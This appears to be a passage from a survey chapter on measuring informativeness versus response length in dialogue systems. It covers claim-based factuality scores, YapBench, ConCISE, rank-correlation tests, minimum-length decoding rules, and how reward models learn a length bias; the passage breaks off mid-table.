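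In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues trained one language model with five methods intended to make it more factual. One method, FAITH, made the model extremely brief. Its biographies contained 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision of all (0.374, against 0.351 for the untrained model) but the lowest F1@K. On a second set of prompts, most of its responses contained no claims at all. Counting those responses as zero gave a precision of 0.101, while excluding them gave 0.781. A paper that reports precision for a terse system needs to state how it scored responses with no claims.

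### Choosing what counts as a complete answer

How well F1@K works depends on how K is chosen. *VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims that the tested systems produced on prompts of the same type, so those systems determine how many claims a complete response should have. If they are all wordy, K rises, and a brief but complete response loses recall. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the pool of systems shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead reports the number of supported claims, which is more transparent but again favors longer responses.

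When a user asks a definite question, dialogue evaluators can choose K better by counting the facts the user needs. For the pharmacy question, K is 3. The short response makes three claims, all supported, so its precision, recall and F1@3 are all 1. If K were instead set to ten, the median number of claims in responses from a pool of verbose systems, the same complete answer would have an F1@10 of 2 × 3 / (3 + 10) = 0.46.

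Another problem is that recall counts any supported claims, so a repeated or irrelevant claim can make up for a missing one that the user needed. The long response makes four claims, counting the closing time twice, and three of them are supported. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 3/3 even though it never mentions the ID, and its F1@3 is 0.86. If an evaluator removes the repeat, two of the remaining three claims are supported, and precision, recall and F1@3 all drop to 0.67.

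This also happens in practice. When Amatya and colleagues removed supported claims that did not address the prompt, precision for the methods that wrote at length fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. The true drop is probably smaller, because a hand check of a sample found that the filter was right about 99 per cent of the claims it kept but only 55 per cent of those it removed. SAFE had included a relevance check, which *VERISCORE* dropped on the ground that it also removed good claims. The 55 per cent figure seems to support that objection.

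For subjects where nobody can write down the needed facts in advance, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list from outside sources. Their method retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them, and has a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings combine into an importance weight, and

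weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all the reference facts

Repeating a fact does not raise the score under this definition, because each reference fact counts only once. Extra claims also added little coverage in the tests. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per reference fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini covered 44.4 per cent of the reference facts and GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6 per cent, but Gemini's precision was ten points lower. Both models are now old, and these recall figures weight all facts equally, but the comparison shows why the number of claims and the coverage should be reported separately.

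Even a good list can lose some of an answer's meaning. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) objects that all these methods treat an answer as a list of independent facts, without order or grouping. In the pharmacy example, "Yes, if you bring her ID" becomes two claims, that the user may collect the prescription and that they need the ID, and the "if" between them disappears. The long response then gets full credit for a bare "yes" that could send the user on a wasted trip.

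The results also vary with the tools. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of the same scorer on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length, and changed their ranking. An evaluator can therefore safely compare two systems only if both are scored in the same way. In a conversation, the evaluator must also exclude any claim the user has already made, a step that none of the formulas above includes.

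### Comparing a response with the shortest sufficient answer

An evaluator can measure how much of a response was unnecessary instead of counting what it contains. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 1,024 questions from each of five collections and compared the lengths of their responses with those of the target answers, most of which were written by people. Every model's average response was longer than the average target on every collection. Where targets averaged 4.0 tokens, GPT-3.5 averaged 12.7, GPT-4o-mini 22.8 and Phi-3-mini 1,671.7. Phi-3-mini's average is not far below the limit of about 2,000 tokens at which the researchers cut responses off, so the model was probably failing to stop rather than giving long answers.

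An evaluator who divides response length by target length can reach a different conclusion from one who subtracts. GPT-4o-mini's responses were 5.7 times the target length on that collection and only 1.8 times on another, where the targets averaged 68.3 tokens. But the excess was 19 tokens on the first and 55 on the second. When the target is a single name, even a few extra words produce a large ratio.

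Some of the text beyond the target is useful. Two of the researchers labelled each stretch of text in 500 responses by its purpose. About 42 per cent was the minimal answer, 21 per cent additional helpful information, 11.5 per cent explanation, 18 per cent irrelevant text and 5 per cent conversational phrases. The researchers did not check whether the minimal answers were correct.

YapBench, a benchmark from January 2026, narrows the comparison to questions for which a short answer is clearly enough. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts and gave each one a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that was still correct and clear. Sixty prompts are empty or ambiguous, such as a lone "42" or "help", and need only a request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for a single line of code.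 For each prompt,

YapScore = max(0, length of response − length of minimal answer)

with both lengths in characters, so that tokenizers make no difference. The researchers take the median for each of the three groups and average the medians to get a YapIndex, in which each group counts equally.

The 76 entries on the leaderboard, some of which are the same model with and without reasoning, range from 22.7 to 1,427 excess characters. The least wordy was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Later models were slightly wordier overall, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. A single index can also hide large differences between types of prompt. GPT-5 had a median excess of 8.5 characters on factual questions and 272.5 on ambiguous input, where it tended to add content nobody had asked for.

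YapBench does not check whether responses are correct. Borisov and colleagues argue that almost any current model can answer its easy questions. That is reasonable for a question like the capital of France, but it would not be for most conversations. The formula also never goes below zero, so a response that is too short, or empty, gets the best possible score. The benchmark measures excess length on prompts that leave no room for useful detail, so an evaluator who applied it to a request for advice would count the advice as excess.

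A minimal answer to the pharmacy question might be "Six. Yes, with her ID." That is 22 characters, so the 10-word response has a YapScore of 21 and the 50-word response has a YapScore of 251.

### Measuring excess without a reference answer

Somebody has to write all those minimal answers. ConCISE, which Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, introduced, avoids this by having a language model shorten the response itself in three ways: a summary in new words, a selection of the original sentences, and a version with every unnecessary word deleted. The score is the average share of the original length that survives:

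ConCISE = (1/3) × (|AS|/|A| + |ES|/|A| + |RW|/|A|)

|A| is the number of words in the response, and the other terms are the lengths of the summary, the selection and the pruned version. (The paper describes them as *differences* in length, but the wordiest responses would then score highest, which contradicts its results.) A score near 1 means there was almost nothing to cut.

The researchers tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and on padded versions of those answers written by GPT-4o. Its scores had a rank correlation with human conciseness ratings of between 0.473 and 0.628, depending on the model that did the shortening. ConCISE also picked the same answer as the human judges in 90 to 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 39 per cent for a language model simply asked to name the more concise one. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers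 told GPT-4o to make the padded answers notably longer without adding any facts. A plain word count would probably have done very well too, but the paper does not report one.

Since ConCISE is a ratio, a long response with no padding can score as well as a short one, which is an advantage over YapScore. But the shortened versions have to preserve the meaning of the original, including any mistakes. Three hand-made compressions of the long pharmacy response keep 9, 21 and 9 of its 50 words, for a score of 0.26, and all three still contain the false claim about Sundays. Compressions of the short response keep 5, 10 and 7 of its 10 words, for a score of 0.73.

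### All the measures on one question

The table adds a third response, the single word "Six." It answers half the question and leaves out two of the three facts. K is 3 for both F1 scores.

| Measure | "Six." | 10 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Expectation-Adjusted Distinct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Dullness penalty, list without pleasantries (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
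| Claims, repeat included | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Supported claims, repeat included | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Precision, repeat included | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1@3, repeat included | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Precision, repeat removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall of the three needed facts | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| F1@3, repeat removed | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Needed facts per word | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Length / length of minimal answer, in words | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
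| YapScore, in characters (lower is better) | 0 | 21 | 251 |
| ConCISE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Length and the plain count of claims rank the 50-word response first. Needed facts per word, YapScore and ConCISE rank "Six." first, and precision and both versions of distinct-1 do not distinguish it from the complete answer. Only recall and F1@3 rank the 10-word response above both others, because they depend on what the user needed to know. If an evaluator has time for only one careful step, the best choice is to list the needed facts. For a question like this, a person can write the list in about a minute and reuse it for every system that answers the same question.

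## Testing whether length tracks informativeness

An evaluator who has scored some responses for informativeness, by counting the facts the user needs or by asking people, can check whether average length would have led to the same conclusions. Published results are mixed. Length tracks informativeness more closely across responses of different lengths from one system than across different systems, but most papers use it to compare systems.

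### Running the test

The evaluator needs each response's length and informativeness score. If people provide the scores, they must be asked how informative the response is, not how appropriate. People also tend to favour longer responses, so a sample of their scores is worth checking against a count of the claims in each response.

Next, the evaluator has to choose whether to compare systems or individual responses. An evaluator who ranks systems by average length needs one average length and one average score for each system. Someone choosing a minimum length for a single system needs to know whether that system's longer responses are more informative than its shorter ones, and should compare individual responses. The two comparisons can give different results, as they did when Cheng and colleagues measured information density in stories.

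A rank correlation measures how far the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of responses or systems, and d is the difference between an item's rank for length and its rank for informativeness. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If there are ties, the formula is not exact, and the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks gives the right value. Ranks work well here because one very long response cannot dominate the result, and the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

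Pooling responses to different prompts can produce a correlation that holds for none of them. Suppose three systems answer "When does the pharmacy close?" in 5, 10 and 15 words and score 3, 2 and 1 for informativeness. They answer "How do I renew my passport?" in 50, 60 and 70 words and score 6, 5 and 4. Longer responses to each question are less informative, so the Spearman correlation within each question is −1. Across all six responses it is 0.54, because there is more to say about renewing a passport. An evaluator should compute the correlation within each prompt and average the results. System averages also avoid the problem, as long as every system answers the same prompts.

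The correlation also needs an interval. For single responses, the evaluator can draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keep every response to each prompt drawn, and recompute the correlation. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results give the interval. For systems, a standard approximation is good enough:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)], with limits z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

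The evaluator uses (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) to convert each limit back to a correlation. For a correlation of 0.7, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85 with thirty systems, but from −0.48 to 0.98 with five.

Most papers compare about five systems or fewer, which is too few to prove much. Five systems can be ranked in 120 orders. If length were unrelated to informativeness, every order would be equally likely, and 28 of them would give a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction. A correlation that strong would therefore occur by chance 23 per cent of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal, with a combined probability of 2 in 120, falls below the usual 5 per cent threshold. With four systems, even a perfect result has a probability of 8 per cent, so no result can meet that threshold.

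Plotting informativeness against length can show a relationship that a rank correlation misses. A rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall, so it can be close to zero when informativeness rises up to some length and then drops.

### Two studies that asked about appropriateness

Mou and colleagues, who described length as reflecting the substance of a reply, published response lengths and human scores for three systems. The baseline wrote each response from the first character to the last. Their own system chose a noun closely tied to the message and built the response outwards from it. The third system was the same as theirs but without the chosen noun. Three volunteers scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for how appropriate it was to the message.

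| Source of responses | Characters per response | Bits per character | Bits per response (approx.) | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.61 | 6.960 | 39 | 0.58 |
| New system without the noun | 5.60 | 6.971 | 39 | 0.46 |
| New system with the noun | 5.31 | 9.139 | 49 | 0.67 |
| People | 9.19 | 8.832 | 81 | not scored |

The best system wrote the shortest responses. They were 5 per cent shorter than the baseline's but contained about 24 per cent more bits, measured by how rare each character was. Three other volunteers compared these two systems directly and preferred the best system in 49.3 per cent of cases and the baseline in 24.7 per cent. The rank correlation between length and human score is −0.5, but three systems are too few for this to be more than very weak evidence. Comparing the two systems whose lengths differ by a hundredth of a character is more informative, because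 their scores differ by 0.12, more than the 0.09 between the baseline and the best system.

The examples in the paper give more support to length as a proxy. In all four, the best system's response has more Chinese characters than the baseline's. When someone announced that they had passed a second-round exam, the baseline answered "Me too!" in three characters, and the best system asked for their score in five. Four chosen examples cannot outweigh an average over the whole test set, but they show that results on individual messages can differ from the average.

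Serban and colleagues also asked workers which response was more appropriate. Their study compared the new system, VHRED, with LSTM and HRED, and covered both short Twitter conversations (at least 20 tokens) and long ones (at least 80). Workers preferred LSTM to VHRED in the short conversations. VHRED's responses averaged 12.29 words over the test set.

| Opponent | Opponent's words per response | Short conversations: preferred VHRED / opponent | Long conversations: preferred VHRED / opponent |
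|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 11.21 | 32.3% / 42.5% | 41.9% / 36.8% |
| HRED | 11.64 | 42.0% / 31.9% | 41.5% / 29.4% |

The system with the longer responses won three of the four comparisons, which counts in favour of length. But HRED wrote slightly more than LSTM and still did worse against VHRED in both short and long conversations. Length also doesn't obviously explain why workers preferred LSTM in short conversations and VHRED in long ones, unless the gap in response length differed between the two, and the paper gives only overall averages. Serban and colleagues thought that LSTM had a shorter memory and so based its responses mainly on the end of the last message, which would hurt it more in a long conversation. The average lengths are all within about one word of each other, so this is a weak test of length.

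Neither study had people rate informativeness, so neither can settle whether length tracks it. Mou and colleagues deliberately left "good" and "bad" undefined to avoid biasing the volunteers towards any system.

### A study that asked about informativeness

Bi and colleagues treat longer responses as better in their results table, but they also had three graduate researchers rate the informativeness of responses from five systems in 100 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The systems were TRS, a plain neural network; CEM, which adds common-sense knowledge; BART, a language model pretrained on general text; and DiffuSeq and the team's own DIFFUSEMP, which both produce text by removing noise step by step.

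| System | Tokens per response | Distinct-2 (%) | Informativeness | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 8.25 | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.69 |
| DiffuSeq | 10.30 | 26.97 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| TRS | 10.53 | 1.55 | 2.31 | 2.96 | 2.49 |
| BART | 11.09 | 14.12 | 3.92 | 3.04 | 2.94 |
| DIFFUSEMP | 14.12 | 29.25 | 4.63 | 3.68 | 3.39 |

The two systems with the longest responses also have the two highest informativeness scores, and the rank correlation over all five systems is 0.7. This is some evidence for length, but it is weak, since a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance 23 per cent of the time. The correlation also depends on which systems are included. Leaving out TRS raises it to 1, and leaving out either BART or DIFFUSEMP lowers it to 0.4.

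The main exception is TRS, whose responses were 28 per cent longer than CEM's but scored lower for informativeness, 2.31 against 2.75. An example in the paper suggests why. When someone said they felt lonely because all their housemates had boyfriends, TRS wrote "I am sorry to hear that" twice, in twelve words. BART said it once and asked whether the person had tried joining any clubs, in eleven words.

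Length correlates more strongly with the empathy ratings (0.9) than with informativeness (0.7), and almost as strongly with relevance (0.6). DIFFUSEMP has the longest responses and the highest score in every human column, so any measure that ranks it first will tend to correlate with all three ratings. Distinct-2, which measures varied wording, has a correlation of 0.9 with informativeness. Five systems are too few to show that 0.9 is better than 0.7, but these results give no reason to think that length is the best of the easily computed measures.

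It is also unclear what the informativeness scores mean, because the paper defines the term in three ways. The main text defines it as whether a response provides rich and meaningful information. An appendix says that it "evaluates grammar correctness and readability", which is a different quality. The rating form covers whether the response is interesting, has rich content and makes the rater want to continue the conversation. The raters presumably followed the form, so the appendix is probably a slip. But the form combines interest with information, and a question that gives the user no information can still make the user want to keep talking.

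### Equal lengths, unequal scores

A more direct way to separate length from informativeness is to compare systems whose responses are about the same length. *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) does this for a method in which a language model answers a question as three different experts, combines their answers into a fourth, and picks the best of the four. For each of 528 open-ended questions, ChatGPT judged which of two responses was more informative. On a sample of these judgements, a human annotator agreed with ChatGPT 93 per cent of the time on average.

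With ChatGPT also writing the responses, the new method averaged 62.15 tokens, and asking the model to reason step by step averaged 60.97. The lengths differ by only 2 per cent, but Do and colleagues report that the step-by-step responses scored significantly lower for informativeness. ExpertPrompting, in which the model answers as a single expert, came closest to the new method on informativeness, even though its responses averaged 46.88 tokens, 23 per cent fewer than the step-by-step ones.

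Length tracks informativeness better in the results from a second model, Mistral 7B. The new method's responses averaged 167.77 tokens there, while no rival averaged more than 77. Do and colleagues therefore reran the comparison, asking three of the rival methods for 170 tokens. The new method still beat two of them on informativeness, but ExpertPrompting came out slightly ahead. Do and colleagues rightly concluded that longer answers are not always more informative, but the rerun also suggests that the new method's original lead over ExpertPrompting owed a good deal to length. Asking ExpertPrompting's single expert for more words seems to have made its answers more informative, or at least led the judge to rate them as more informative.

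The judge's instructions also matter, because Do and colleagues define informativeness as including detail, in-depth insights, supporting evidence and multiple perspectives. A method that combines three experts is designed to supply multiple perspectives, and the other three qualities take words. These models date from 2023, but a newer study with a different measure also finds that extra words add some information.

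### Counting words and claims together

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* provides the strongest evidence that length tracks informativeness. The researchers simulated 18,000 conversations in which one language model played a cook following a recipe and another played the assistant. They varied the cook's manner. A hyper-efficient cook said things like "next", an engagement-seeking one asked many questions, and an impolite one issued commands and insults. For each recipe step, the researchers counted the assistant's words and had a model count the distinct claims in them. The table lists words, then claims, for three of the five kinds of cook.

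| Assistant | Hyper-efficient cook | Impolite cook | Engagement-seeking cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 42.6 / 1.59 | 66.2 / 1.73 | 76.9 / 2.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 / 1.87 | 63.2 / 2.11 | 69.8 / 2.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.3 / 1.46 | 44.4 / 1.63 | 57.5 / 2.02 |

For each assistant, more words went with more claims. Across the five kinds of cook, the rank correlation between words and claims was 0.9 for DeepSeek and Qwen and higher for Llama. Across all fifteen combinations of assistant and cook, it was about 0.85.

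Word counts match claim counts much less closely in amount than in order. From the hyper-efficient cook to the engagement-seeking one, words rose by 63 to 89 per cent but claims by only 21 to 38 per cent. DeepSeek used about 27 words per claim with the hyper-efficient cook, and about 60 words for each extra claim with the engagement-seeking cook. When the researchers plotted claims against words, the curve rose steeply at first and flattened after 50 to 100 words, beyond which more text often added less than half a claim. If one system writes 80 per cent more than another, an evaluator should therefore not expect it to give anything close to 80 per cent more information.

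Comparing different assistants by length is harder still. With the impolite cook, DeepSeek wrote 5 per cent more words than Llama but made 18 per cent fewer claims. With the hyper-efficient cook, the two wrote almost the same amount, but Llama made 18 per cent more claims. The assistant that wrote the most made the most claims with only two of the five kinds of cook. Length did identify the least informative assistant, Qwen, which wrote the least and made the fewest claims with every kind of cook.

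The number of questions a cook asked could also explain the high correlation within each assistant. The figures are totals for a recipe step, and a cook could ask up to two questions before moving on. A cook who asks more gets more words and more claims, even if no single response is longer. The prompt therefore varies along with the length, which a test within prompts is meant to prevent.

The model's claim counts are reasonably reliable. On 158 steps that people also counted, its counts had a correlation of 0.70 with theirs, about the same as the 0.73 between two human counters. Repeated information counted only once. But the counts include false claims as well as true ones, so part of the rise with length could be errors.

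### Changing the text on purpose

A correlation cannot show the effect of shortening a given message. Tao, Mines and Agrawal (2024) tested this in *Making a Long Story Short in Conversation Modeling*, using about 2,800 human-written question-and-answer exchanges. They had GPT-3 shorten each answer as far as possible while keeping its meaning. For example, "Yeah, Richard said something to me that I didn't appreciate" became "Richard offended me". They then reviewed every shortened version by hand and dropped those that had changed the sense. On average, the answers went from 15.6 words to 4.3, a cut of about 72 per cent.

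Tao and colleagues then had GPT-3 continue each conversation from both the long and the short version, and compared each continuation with what the original speaker had said next. Cutting almost three-quarters of the words made little difference to what the model said next. Automatic similarity scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. In a small human check of 40 examples, annotators judged the long version's continuation closer 22.5 per cent of the time and the short version's closer 23 per cent of the time. For the rest, they chose both or neither.

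That does not prove the missing words were uninformative. The short version omits that Richard *said* something, which a friend might want to know. The question before each answer also gave GPT-3 a lot of context, and a model that tends to write generic continuations will write one from either version. Still, the experiment shows how much the length of a message can change while its main point stays the same.

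GPT-3's continuations stayed about equally long whichever version it received. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking in a Crowd* that newer models that reason before they answer can react strongly to what they are given. They put 6,828 multiple-choice science questions to Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, adding a short piece of helpful, irrelevant or misleading background. One question asked which figure of speech was used in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant any more because it is too crowded. The misleading background claimed that a paradox is just an exaggeration. The three kinds of background were about equally long, averaging 34 to 37 tokens, so any difference in the responses had to come from the background's content.

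With reasoning switched on, misleading background produced the longest responses and lowered accuracy, while helpful background produced the shortest responses. Qwen3-8B answered 96.2 per cent of the questions correctly with no background, 79.9 per cent with one misleading piece and 77.3 per cent with another. Hunyuan-7B's accuracy fell from 83.1 per cent to 71.2 and 68.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' responses grew longer as they tried to reconcile the background with information learned in training.

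In the same experiment, however, switching reasoning on also lengthened the responses, and without any background it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 86.4 to 96.2 per cent and Hunyuan-7B's from 70.1 to 83.1. An evaluator who saw only that responses had become longer could not have known whether accuracy had gone up or down. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also narrower than informativeness, because it covers only whether the answer is true and ignores everything else the response tells the user. Much of the added text was reasoning, which a dialogue system may never show.

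### When the score itself depends on length

An automatic score can also create a correlation with length that is unrelated to the quality of the responses. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *RECOM*. They had five language models answer 11,528 open-ended questions from Reddit and scored each answer by its similarity to the comments people had posted. They told all five models to stay under 50 words, but the average answer ranged from 11.9 words for Qwen2.5-7B to 32.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

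The researchers first tested whether the scores could distinguish real answers from random ones. They shuffled the answers so that each question got an answer to a different question, and measured how far the scores fell. Shuffling leaves the overall distribution of lengths unchanged, so length alone cannot produce the drop. They then checked whether the drop for individual questions depended on the length of the answer or of the comments. Across 210 analyses, covering every combination of score and model, length typically explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the drop.

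BERTScore precision, one of the scores, measures how well each token in an answer matches some token in a human comment. It ranked the five models from best to worst in exactly the order of their answer lengths, shortest first, a rank correlation of −1. By the counting argument above, that would be statistically significant even with only five systems. Yet Krishnappa and colleagues attribute the order mainly to the score. The comments averaged only 19 words, and a short answer is easier to match in full. On the same answers, a score that compares the overall meaning of an answer with that of the comments has a correlation of only 0.2 with length.

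To see how much of the ranking came from length, the researchers fitted one straight line to all the answers from all five models:

score = a + b × words + remainder

They then compared the models on the remainder, the part of the score that the line does not account for. This comparison requires a single line for all the models, because a separate line for each would absorb every model's average, and all the differences between models would vanish whatever their cause. The largest gap between two models on BERTScore precision shrank from 0.63 standard deviations to 0.09. For a third score, MoverScore, the largest gap barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34, so length was not the cause of that gap.

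Three language models also judged a sample of the answers for relevance to the question and for how well they reflected the discussion. These judges too found little difference between the five models, although the most verbose wrote nearly three times as much as the least verbose. Relevance and agreement with Reddit are different from informativeness, so these results cannot show which model told users the most. They do show that an evaluator who tests length against an automatic score should first find out whether that score rewards short or long responses by design, because otherwise a strong correlation, in either direction, may only reflect how the score works.

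## How responses get longer without saying more

A system's average response length also depends on choices unrelated to the information available to it. Changing one setting can more than double the average, and ordinary training can raise it even when nobody has asked for longer responses.

### Why beam search stops early

A dialogue system marks a response as finished with an end token. At each step, beam search keeps only the most probable responses so far, finished or not (ten in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*).

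Short responses have an advantage in this search because a response can stop in only one way but continue in many. Suppose a system has written "I like dogs" and gives the end token a probability of 0.3. The other 0.7 is divided among all the words that might come next. Stopping multiplies the probability of the response by 0.3. Adding four words and then stopping takes five tokens, and even if each has a probability of 0.6, together they multiply it by 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. Beam search therefore ranks the short response higher, even though the system was more likely to continue than to stop.

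The minimum-length rule sets the end token's probability to zero until the response has n tokens. The rule doesn't change the model, so it adds no knowledge to it. In a variant, a classifier trained on human conversations predicts which of four length ranges the next turn will fall into, and that prediction sets the minimum, so a greeting can have a lower minimum than a story.

To test these settings, the team had each version of its chatbot talk to itself. Human evaluators read two conversations side by side, one from a version with a minimum and one from a version without, and chose which speaker they would rather talk to for a long conversation. Each comparison had about 140 judgements.

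| Minimum length | Preferred the version with a minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |
| Predicted: 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens | 69% |
| Predicted: 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens | 81% |

A minimum of 5 tokens made no clear difference, and raising the minimum above 20 brought no further gain. Judged by average length, the chatbot with a minimum of 40 would seem much more informative than the one with a minimum of 20, but the evaluators showed no sign of liking it more. The team never compared those two versions directly, so they could have missed a small difference.

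When people talked to the chatbot, requiring at least 20 tokens per response raised its average length from 9.5 tokens to 21.3. People talking to each other averaged 18.0. Evaluators were evenly split between Google's chatbot Meena and the version without the minimum, but 75 per cent preferred the version with the minimum to Meena.

The rule may have changed which of the team's own systems evaluators preferred. Without a minimum length, they preferred the system that selected human-written responses over the one that generated its own, by 67 per cent to 33. In a later test with a minimum of 20, they preferred the system that generated its responses, by 71 per cent to 29. The later test also used conversations with people instead of self-chats, but the paper names the longer responses as the main difference.

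### One chatbot at two lengths

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared the same chatbot with and without the 20-token minimum. They collected ratings in five ways. In three, workers saw both versions side by side. In the other two, workers rated one version at a time, and the researchers sampled the ratings to see how often the longer version scored higher. The table gives the longer version's win rate, the share of comparisons it won.

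| What workers judged | Preferred for a long conversation | More human | More interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses at each turn | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Two conversations with people | 77% | 77% | 85% |
| Two self-chats | 82% | 83% | 73% |
| One version, each response | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| One version, whole conversation | 58% | 59% | 65% |

The chatbot version with longer responses won 73 to 85 per cent of comparisons when raters saw both versions side by side, but only 52 to 65 per cent when they rated one version at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing both versions together makes the difference in length much easier to notice. Rating one version at a time was not a weaker method in general. It gave a large version of the chatbot win rates of 52 to 66 per cent over a small one, against 49 to 61 per cent side by side.

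The first row also overstates how one-sided the workers' choices were, because it leaves out the opening turn and counts each conversation as a win for the version that won more turns. When every turn is counted separately, including the opening one, the longer version's win rate for preference is 63 per cent.

The extra length did seem to make responses more interesting. Workers who rated one version at a time marked 44 per cent of the longer version's responses as interesting, compared with 35 per cent of the shorter version's. The two versions scored almost the same on preference, at 70 and 71 per cent. Workers who explained their choices often used words such as "information" and "detailed", so the rule may have brought out details that beam search would have cut off. But neither study counted claims, so we don't know how much of the extra text was new information.

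### Saying everything twice

Repetition is a simpler way to lengthen a response. *POSSCORE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used it to test automatic metrics for conversational search, in which a system answers requests for information in ordinary language. The researchers took pairs of responses to the same message, where people had rated one response higher or found it more helpful, and measured how often each metric agreed with the human choice. They then duplicated the text of every poorer response and measured again.

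All five metrics compare a response with a reference. BLEU and METEOR mainly match words. Embedding average represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compares the averages of the two texts. POSSCORE, the team's own metric, is similar but treats words such as nouns and verbs separately. Topic-Chat and PersonaChat are collections of casual conversation, and MSDialog comes from a help forum for Microsoft products. Each cell shows the agreement before and after duplication.

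| Metric | Topic-Chat | PersonaChat | MSDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, two-word version | 61.6% → 71.8% | 48.8% → 65.2% | 55.2% → 53.5% |
| BLEU, four-word version | 60.7% → 71.5% | 43.9% → 69.8% | 54.5% → 54.1% |
| METEOR | 65.1% → 65.3% | 54.3% → 61.6% | 54.7% → 50.8% |
| Embedding average | 64.2% → 64.2% | 66.2% → 66.2% | 55.6% → 55.6% |
| POSSCORE | 74.0% → 75.6% | 68.9% → 71.0% | 56.9% → 58.7% |

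Agreement rises when a metric gives the duplicated responses lower scores. BLEU lowered their scores sharply on the two casual collections. It divides the number of matching word sequences by the total number of sequences in the response. It counts a repeated sequence only as often as it appears in the reference, so a second copy adds to the total but rarely to the matches. BLEU also penalises responses shorter than the reference. Doubling a short response reduces that penalty, which may explain the slight fall on MSDialog.

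Embedding average did not change, because a second copy of every word leaves the average the same. POSSCORE uses only averages and percentages, so by its published formula it should not have changed either. It still showed small gains, possibly because the software labelled some parts of speech differently in the doubled text.

Duplicating a response doubles its word count without adding information. An evaluator can check any proposed measure of informativeness the same way. If the score rises when a response is duplicated, it partly reflects length. Hu and colleagues used a similar copy-and-paste test on model judges.

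### How a reward model learns that longer is better

Training can lengthen responses without any rule about length. Many developers train their systems with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. People (or a substitute, such as votes on a forum) choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a score R, and its training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula

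P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Suppose the longer response is preferred in a share q of the pairs, and the reward model's only input is which response is longer. The best fit then gives the longer response an advantage of ln[q / (1 − q)], which is positive whenever q is more than half. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7, 59.6 and 63.1 per cent of pairs in three preference datasets, which gives advantages of 0.23, 0.39 and 0.54.

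In the next stage, the dialogue system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Even if people choose the longer response only 56 times in 100, the system earns a higher reward by writing more every time, including on questions where people would have chosen the shorter response.

Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models relied heavily on length, even though the models could use much more information. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 in the three collections. For most training pairs, the models had barely learned to tell the preferred response from the other one. When they were confident, they had usually scored the longer response higher, whether they were right or wrong.

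### How much of the improvement was length

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group cannot come from a large change in length. They also trained systems with no learned reward model at all, using only

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

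where L is a target length. This reward is highest when the response has exactly L tokens, whatever it says. Language models standing in for human annotators then compared each trained system with the system before this training.

| Collection | Tokens before → after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
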